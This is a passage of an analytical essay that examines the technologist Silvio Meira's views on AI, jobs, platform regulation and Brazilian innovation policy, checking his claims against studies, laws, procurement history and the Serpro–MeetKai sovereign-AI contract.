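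Unpredictability makes the responsibility harder to meet, because a company cannot check every answer a language model might give the way it can check a fixed page before publishing it. It can, however, restrict the chatbot to approved texts or require a person to confirm any promise of money. Brazilian companies have good reason to do so, since the country's Consumer Defence Code binds a supplier to any sufficiently precise information it gives about an offer.

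### Ten times the work, ten times the market

Meira sees the opportunity in connecting people and AI agents in networks, not in firing call-centre staff. He told Brazil Journal that if AI lets each person do the work of ten, a company should pursue ten times the market. A company that fires its call-centre staff would have to hire technical staff to run the AI, he argues, and if AI is used only to replace people, it may replace the chief executive next.

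The number of workers a company needs is proportional to its sales divided by its output per worker. If output per worker rises tenfold and sales only double, the company needs a fifth of its current staff. To keep everyone, it has to increase its sales tenfold as well.

Lower prices can produce some of that growth. Suppose labour is the only cost and the price falls to a tenth. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%, sales rise tenfold and no jobs are lost. If the same cut raises sales by about half a percent, sales roughly triple and two thirds of the jobs are lost. Demand for software might well rise tenfold at a tenth of the price, but the number of calls about lost luggage won't.

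Competition makes tenfold growth harder. A company with more than a tenth of its market cannot grow tenfold unless the market grows. A smaller company could take its rivals' customers, but the jobs it saves would then be lost at those rivals. If all companies follow Meira's advice at once, they can succeed only by finding new demand.

This sometimes happens. James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) describes how cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average American urban bank branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them, and the number of tellers did not collapse. In a less hopeful case, Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had helped it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

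The employment studies of 2026 do not show mass dismissals, but they do show changes in the employment of young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, however, Head Topics (2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so there may be another cause.

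These results show a gap in Meira's advice, because a company can keep all its staff, as he recommends, and still stop hiring beginners. In 2021 he told Carreira that if many more Brazilians left school able to code and speak English, their job market would be the whole world. Junior programming is now among the jobs most exposed to AI, so that route looks much less secure.

There is less evidence from Brazil. In January 2025, Empresas & Negócios (2025) cited an International Labour Organization estimate that generative AI could affect 37% of the country's jobs, including jobs it would make easier. PwC reports in its 2026 barometer of AI and jobs that the companies with the largest productivity gains are raising both pay and headcount. Meira would expect this, although successful companies tend to hire more anyway, and PwC sells advice on AI. PwC also reports that some entry-level jobs are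 growing while others shrink.

Meira is more worried about jobs in his paper with Primo Braga than in the interview. They cite an estimate that Brazil would lose a net 2.6 million jobs between 2023 and 2027, with digitisation and automation contributing significantly. They call for strong social protection and help for people changing careers, which implies that companies will not save every job by expanding. So far, total employment has risen, from about 99 million people at the end of 2022 to more than 102 million in late 2025, according to IBGE's household survey, though it might have risen faster without automation.

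### The driver in Maré

Meira thinks that some manual workers are safer from AI than office staff. He told Brazil Journal that drivers in New Delhi or on the outskirts of Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and Recife are extremely difficult to replace, because their surroundings keep changing and are hard to put into code. He asked his interviewer to imagine a driverless car in Maré, a group of favelas in Rio, and contrasted Maré with Germany, where even the road signs stand at the same height. Roboticists have similarly argued since the 1980s that it is often harder to make machines move around like a person than to make them do sums or play chess.

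He had sounded more confident about the technology a year earlier. Meira and colleagues wrote in the e-book that AI already allows cars to act autonomously and safely, with exceptions, "of course".

Driverless cars have since spread further than his comparison with Germany suggests. Waymo, Google's sister company, provided more than ten million driverless rides in American cities in 2025, and Baidu runs a large service in Wuhan, where traffic is much less orderly than in a German town. These cars learn from recorded driving, so programmers don't have to describe every situation in advance. But both companies choose and map their service areas carefully, and neither has shown that its cars could cope with Maré's narrow lanes and sudden roadblocks.

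Low pay may protect Brazilian drivers' jobs for longer than difficult streets do. A driverless car needs expensive sensors and computers, and remote support staff, and its owner recovers that money by not paying a driver. That saves much less in Recife than in San Francisco, so a company would have reason to wait even if the car could handle every street in Recife.

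## What does he want from platforms, regulators and the Brazilian state?

Companies that follow Meira's advice end up doing business on platforms, often on someone else's. He calls this setting *figital* space, from the Portuguese words for "physical" and "digital". O Mundo Diplomático's *O mundo é FÍGITAL* traces the word to shops that sell both in person and online, and says people now use it wherever the line between physical and digital is unclear. Meira's version adds a third, social dimension.

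Choosing a restaurant is an example. The restaurant is on a street, the map is on a phone, and the reviews come from other people. The company that runs the map decides which restaurants appear first, so it influences where people go and spend their money.

### From the naive internet to the algorithmic one

In a 2023 interview, as Garcia and colleagues summarise it, Meira argued that the internet had moved from a "naive" phase to one in which algorithms define and control our behaviour. The shift itself is easy to accept, since early social networks mostly showed people their contacts' newest posts first, while today's feeds rank posts by how likely they are to hold each user's attention.

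"Control" is harder to defend. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for thousands of Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they reported that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but that their political attitudes had hardly changed after three months. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on attitudes when they reordered the feeds of about 1,200 X users for ten days. Showing people fewer posts hostile to political opponents warmed their feelings towards the other side by about two points on a 100-point scale.

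Algorithms therefore clearly affect how long people stay on a platform, and they can shift some attitudes a little. Neither experiment could measure the effect of a whole society using ranked feeds for years, so Meira may still be right about that larger effect.

### Not just a telephone wire

He had already told de Pierro that Facebook should be regulated. He argued that social media grew so fast because the law treated companies like Facebook as intermediaries with no responsibility for content, like a telephone wire. But Facebook also intervenes editorially, which in his view makes it practically a global news station.

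As examples, he asked whether Facebook should be free to carry adverts that encourage Nazi or fascist behaviour, or political adverts with outright lies. Pesquisa FAPESP's English version, *Silvio Meira* (2021), mistranslates the Portuguese *propaganda*, which here means advertising, as "propaganda". The difference matters because a platform takes money for an advert and can check it before it runs, so it is much easier to hold the company responsible for adverts than for every message its users post.

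Brazilian law has since moved in this direction. Under the 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it ignored a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection was too broad. Platforms are now presumed liable for illegal adverts and paid promotion, and they must act without a court order against some serious content, including racism and attacks on democracy. Victims of defamation still need a court order. The ruling covers the Nazi adverts Meira asked about, but far fewer of the political lies, because many lies are legal.

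### Ransomware and lung scans

Meira is more cautious about regulating the technology itself. He told de Pierro that he could write code to take personal data hostage and demand a ransom in bitcoin, or an algorithm to find cancer in images of lungs. He said the programming principle is the same, and the difference is the ethical education and values of the person using it. He called this a dilemma because society must leave researchers free to produce useful results without creating the conditions for crime.

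If the same technique serves both purposes, a law against the technique would stop the cancer research too. A law against harmful uses would not. Brazil already had most of the rules his two examples require. Breaking into someone's device and extorting money are crimes whatever software the criminal uses. The health regulator, Anvisa, treats diagnostic software as a medical device and can demand evidence that it works.

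In the harder cases, AI serves a lawful purpose but causes harm. A bank that uses AI to assess loans has no criminal intent, but the system may still turn people down because of where they live. Programmers with good values won't solve this if nobody checks the results. Meira's dilemma leaves out this kind of discrimination, although he had warned about it.

He did suggest one kind of advance control, though for genetics. He said that only qualified people who had passed certain tests should be allowed to manipulate genes. Brazil has a similar rule for institutions, which need a biosafety certificate before they can do genetic engineering. Licensing programmers would be much harder, because anyone with a laptop can write code, and Meira didn't say he wanted to do it.

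The main proposal for an AI law is bill 2338 of 2023, whose stated aims are to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Senate approved an amended version in December 2024. *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (Brasil de Fato, 2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which could count as low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk when it watches crowds in public places. The rules therefore depend on the use, which is close to what Meira's dilemma implies. The Senate's text also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

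That approach works less well for general-purpose models. The same model can help one person write malicious code and another analyse medical images, so its developer can't assign it a single risk category based on its use. The developer has to limit what the model will do, or who may use it, before knowing what each user wants. Meira gave his example nearly two years before ChatGPT was released, when the person with bad values still had to know how to program.

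The Senate sent *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, 2023). The bill's status in December 2026 is unclear. Meira does not seem to have commented on it publicly.

Meira has been fairly relaxed about people losing control of AI. The 2023 e-book he wrote with four colleagues tried to calm fears that machines would exterminate humanity. President Lula is more alarmed. Meio News' *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026) reports his warning that AI is a monster that will escape human control. Meira sat on Lula's advisory council in 2025. Meira's relaxed view is also in some tension with his own claim, also made in 2023, that algorithms control people's behaviour. Both can be true if the companies that own the algorithms remain in charge of them, but then those companies are a reason for concern.

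### A decade without a strategy

When de Pierro asked what Brazil lacked, Meira answered "strategy". He said the country had gone another decade without one and was lost in industry, science, technology, innovation and entrepreneurship. He saw no sign of an innovation strategy for the next two, five or ten years.

This complaint is wrong if read literally, because Brazil had national science and technology strategies for 2012–2015 and 2016–2022, an industrial plan called Brasil Maior from 2011 and a digital transformation strategy from 2018. But Meira defines strategy as turning aspirations into capabilities, and a document alone doesn't meet that standard. In 2020 the federal government froze most of the money in the national science fund, which left researchers with little money to carry out the strategy. The complaint is fair if it means that governments kept publishing plans and failed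 to pay for them.

He also blamed services, saying their productivity had not changed in 50 years, which left industry isolated, while farming had improved a great deal. Estimates from the FGV, a Brazilian business school and research institute, partly support him. Since the mid-1990s, productivity has grown strongly in farming and barely risen in services. But it has fallen slightly in industry, so manufacturers have problems of their own that better services might not solve.

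Meira doesn't expect companies to fill the gap because, he argued, no company has ever set a nation's course. He wants the state to set challenges that may take decades and to bring universities and companies together to meet them, as UFPE did on a small scale with its 15-year plan for Recife.

Meira's preferred policy tool is technology procurement, in which a government describes a problem that no existing product solves, pays one or more developers to work on it and accepts that they may fail. The developer gets money and a first customer before there is a market, and the government may get something that was not already for sale.

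### Missiles, rockets and 5G

Meira told de Pierro that DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, created the whole electronics revolution in the United States. This is a large exaggeration. Bell Labs, owned by a telephone company, produced the transistor in 1947, eleven years before the agency existed. Engineers at two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, developed the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. DARPA made its great contributions later, above all the computer network that led to the internet.

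The true history makes a better case for government procurement than his version does. The US government didn't invent integrated circuits, but it bought enough of them to create an industry. In the early 1960s, almost the only buyers were the Air Force, for its Minuteman missiles, and NASA, for the Apollo guidance computer. They paid high prices for unproven parts, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. The average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to under $3 in 1968, by which time most sales were to other customers.

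He also said that state projects were the foundation of drug research and fine chemistry in England, which is partly true. César Milstein and Georges Köhler discovered how to make monoclonal antibodies, now the basis of many drugs, at a publicly funded laboratory in Cambridge in 1975. But James Black developed the first widely used beta blocker at a private company, ICI.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is his best example. Meira said it succeeded partly because Musk won a NASA contract worth $480 million. None of the main early awards matches that figure:

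| Year | NASA award to SpaceX | Initial value |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Development of a rocket and cargo capsule | $278 million |
| 2008 | Twelve cargo flights to the space station | $1.6 billion |
| 2012 | Development of a capsule for astronauts | $440 million |

The 2008 contract mattered more than the 2012 award he may have been thinking of. It came that December, when the company was close to bankruptcy and had reached orbit only once, after three failures.

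Under the 2006 agreement, an example of this kind of procurement, NASA paid SpaceX a fixed sum for each milestone it reached, such as a design review or a test flight, and SpaceX had to cover any extra costs. NASA ended a similar agreement with a second company, Rocketplane Kistler, in 2007 because the company had failed to raise enough private money. NASA had paid it about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and gave the rest to a competitor. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, which NASA later estimated would have cost about $4 billion under its traditional approach and about $1.7 billion under a more commercial one.

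Brazil would find it difficult to copy this in full. NASA had a space station to supply, engineers who could judge the tests, and enough money to back two companies and have one fail. An agency without that expertise could easily pay for milestones that mean little.

The 5G example is weaker. Meira complained that Brazil would have no 5G platform of its own because it had not invested, unlike China and the Nordic countries. He said the United States had not invested in one either and had chosen apps such as Facebook and WhatsApp instead. But the American company Qualcomm owns many of the essential 5G patents and makes the modems in a large share of phones, although the main suppliers of 5G networks are Huawei and ZTE in China, Ericsson in Sweden, Nokia in Finland and Samsung in South Korea.

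It is also doubtful that the Americans chose badly. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, had more than three times the combined revenue of Ericsson and Nokia. A country may still want its own network equipment for security rather than economic growth, and Brazil would have to state which goal its strategy served.

Meira also thought it absurd for Brazil to join the trade dispute between the United States and China over 5G. Brazil mostly stayed out. The government's 2021 auction of 5G frequencies let telephone companies keep using Huawei equipment, with stricter rules for a separate federal government network. The winning companies had to cover remote towns and roads and pay for internet access in public schools. This was a long-term policy for using 5G, but it did little to help Brazil produce the technology.

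He was right that Brazil seldom uses technology procurement. The law has allowed it since 2004, but the most important case came only four months before his interview appeared. In September 2020, before anyone knew whether AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine worked, the federal health institute Fiocruz signed a technology procurement contract with the company for the ingredients of about 100 million doses and the technology to make the vaccine. The state took a risk and gained a new capability, as Meira recommends, although a foreign university and a foreign company had invented the vaccine.

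### Innovation on stage

In Grupo Amanhã's undated article *O Brasil é o campeão mundial de inovação de palcos*, Meira calls Brazil the world champion of innovation on stage and says that truly innovative ideas must at least be tested. Garcia and colleagues report that he also attacks "innovation theatre", by which he means following fashions and ignoring real problems.

Brazil produces plenty of AI research but has difficulty turning it into commercial applications. Nascimento (2025), in *Desafio do Brasil é transformar IA em aplicações de uso comercial*, reports that the country ranked 15th in the world for AI publications between 2000 and 2022, and first in Latin America, ten places above Mexico. In José (2024), *Universidade precisa ter sinergia com o mercado*, the science minister, Luciana Santos, said that Brazil had to break down the barrier between universities and private companies.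 Asked about low university pay, she also said that many AI specialists leave for companies after their doctorates. That movement is part of what Meira wants, as long as the companies are in Brazil.

### The plans that followed

Brazil published a national AI strategy in April 2021, three months after Meira's interview. It had few measurable targets and no budget of its own, so it did little to prove him wrong. The Brazilian AI Plan, which the government presented in July 2024, is more serious. It covers 2024 to 2028 and sets out spending of about R$23 billion:

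| Part of the plan | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation in companies | 13.79 | 60% |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 | 25% |
| Better public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Training | 1.15 | 5% |
| Projects with immediate impact | 0.44 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

More than half of the total is credit. Cheap loans help companies do what they already think is profitable, whereas in technology procurement the state chooses the problem and pays for the attempt. Meira's argument that companies don't plan for a country therefore applies to much of this budget, unless the lenders attach strong conditions. The plan is also short by his standards, because he praised countries that pursued a challenge for decades.

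Other policies extend further into the future. The industrial policy Nova Indústria Brasil, launched in January 2024, has targets for 2033, and a new science and technology strategy runs to 2034. Academia Brasileira de Ciências (2025) considers that strategy an advance on earlier ones, partly because it connects science with industrial policy and national sovereignty. Meira predicted that no innovation strategy would appear within ten years, but one now exists, at least on paper.

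It is too early to say whether these plans will build anything lasting. In July 2025 the Senate's science committee chose the AI strategy and the AI plan for its yearly policy review (Senado Federal, 2025). Senator Marcos Pontes, who proposed the review, was science minister when the government published the 2021 strategy, so he was asking the committee to judge some of his own work.

### A sovereign AI with an American parent

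One project comes closer to what Meira asked for, because a state company is trying to obtain an AI platform that does not yet exist. Serpro, the federal data-processing company, signed a five-year contract with MeetKai Brasil on 27 July 2026 to develop and sell a "sovereign" national platform. Under the contract, described in *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana* (Queiroz, 2026), Serpro provides the data centres and the sales force, and MeetKai builds the language models.

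The losing bidder, WideLabs, complained to the federal audit court (TCU), which suspended the contract in September. On 2 December the court unanimously lifted the suspension, but it hasn't decided whether the selection was lawful. It found only that the project could go ahead for now without irreversible harm to public money, and warned that Serpro and MeetKai were continuing at their own risk.

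MeetKai had beaten WideLabs by 26 points, 475 to 449. The court's technical staff found possible irregularities in 75 of the 85 points MeetKai received for technical capacity. It had received some of these points for certificates issued to its American parent company. The auditors also questioned 20 points for professional ties that MeetKai formalised after the call for bids and 10 for incomplete evidence about quality certification. Losing those 30 points alone would have put WideLabs first.

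It is also unclear what "sovereign" means when the parent company is American. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can in some circumstances require a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Keeping the data in Serpro's buildings may therefore not protect it from such a demand if MeetKai can access it. The court says it must still examine this, along with the platform's possible dependence on foreign models.

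The contract also differs from the procurement that Meira praised. NASA paid SpaceX at each milestone, before there was a finished rocket. Serpro guarantees no payment to MeetKai, which receives a share of the income only once customers pay. This protects public money, but MeetKai must finance development. The expected revenue is only R$31.4 million over five years, or about R$6 million a year. Serpro can't begin selling until the partners agree on a business plan and test the sovereignty controls.

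Meira gave his interviews to de Pierro, Carreira and Brazil Journal before the AI plan, the Senate's vote and the Serpro contract, so they cannot be taken as his opinion of those later developments.

### Nicolelis and the data centres

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, a Brazilian pioneer of brain-machine interfaces, also complains that the country has no national project, but draws a very different conclusion. Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026) reports his view that AI, data centres and the power of big technology companies threaten Brazil's sovereignty and democracy. He says these companies want governments and individuals to depend on them, and that they spread a myth that everyone will have to use AI for everything.

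Meira tells companies almost exactly that when he warns that those who misunderstand AI will not survive. He and Nicolelis would judge a new data centre differently. Meira's low estimate of Brazil's stock of AI chips implies that the country would need many more machines to run the largest models itself. Nicolelis thinks that building data centres without a public debate could make the country more dependent. Either could be right about a particular data centre, depending on who owns the machines, who may use them and who pays for the electricity. For example, a data centre that a foreign company runs for foreign customers adds little to Brazil's own capacity.

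Nicolelis goes too far in the other direction when he says in Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026) that the end of AI would make no difference to ordinary people. Two months earlier he had criticised the use of automated systems in the courts and health care. If those systems affect verdicts and treatment, ordinary people would notice their disappearance, including people who have never used a chatbot.
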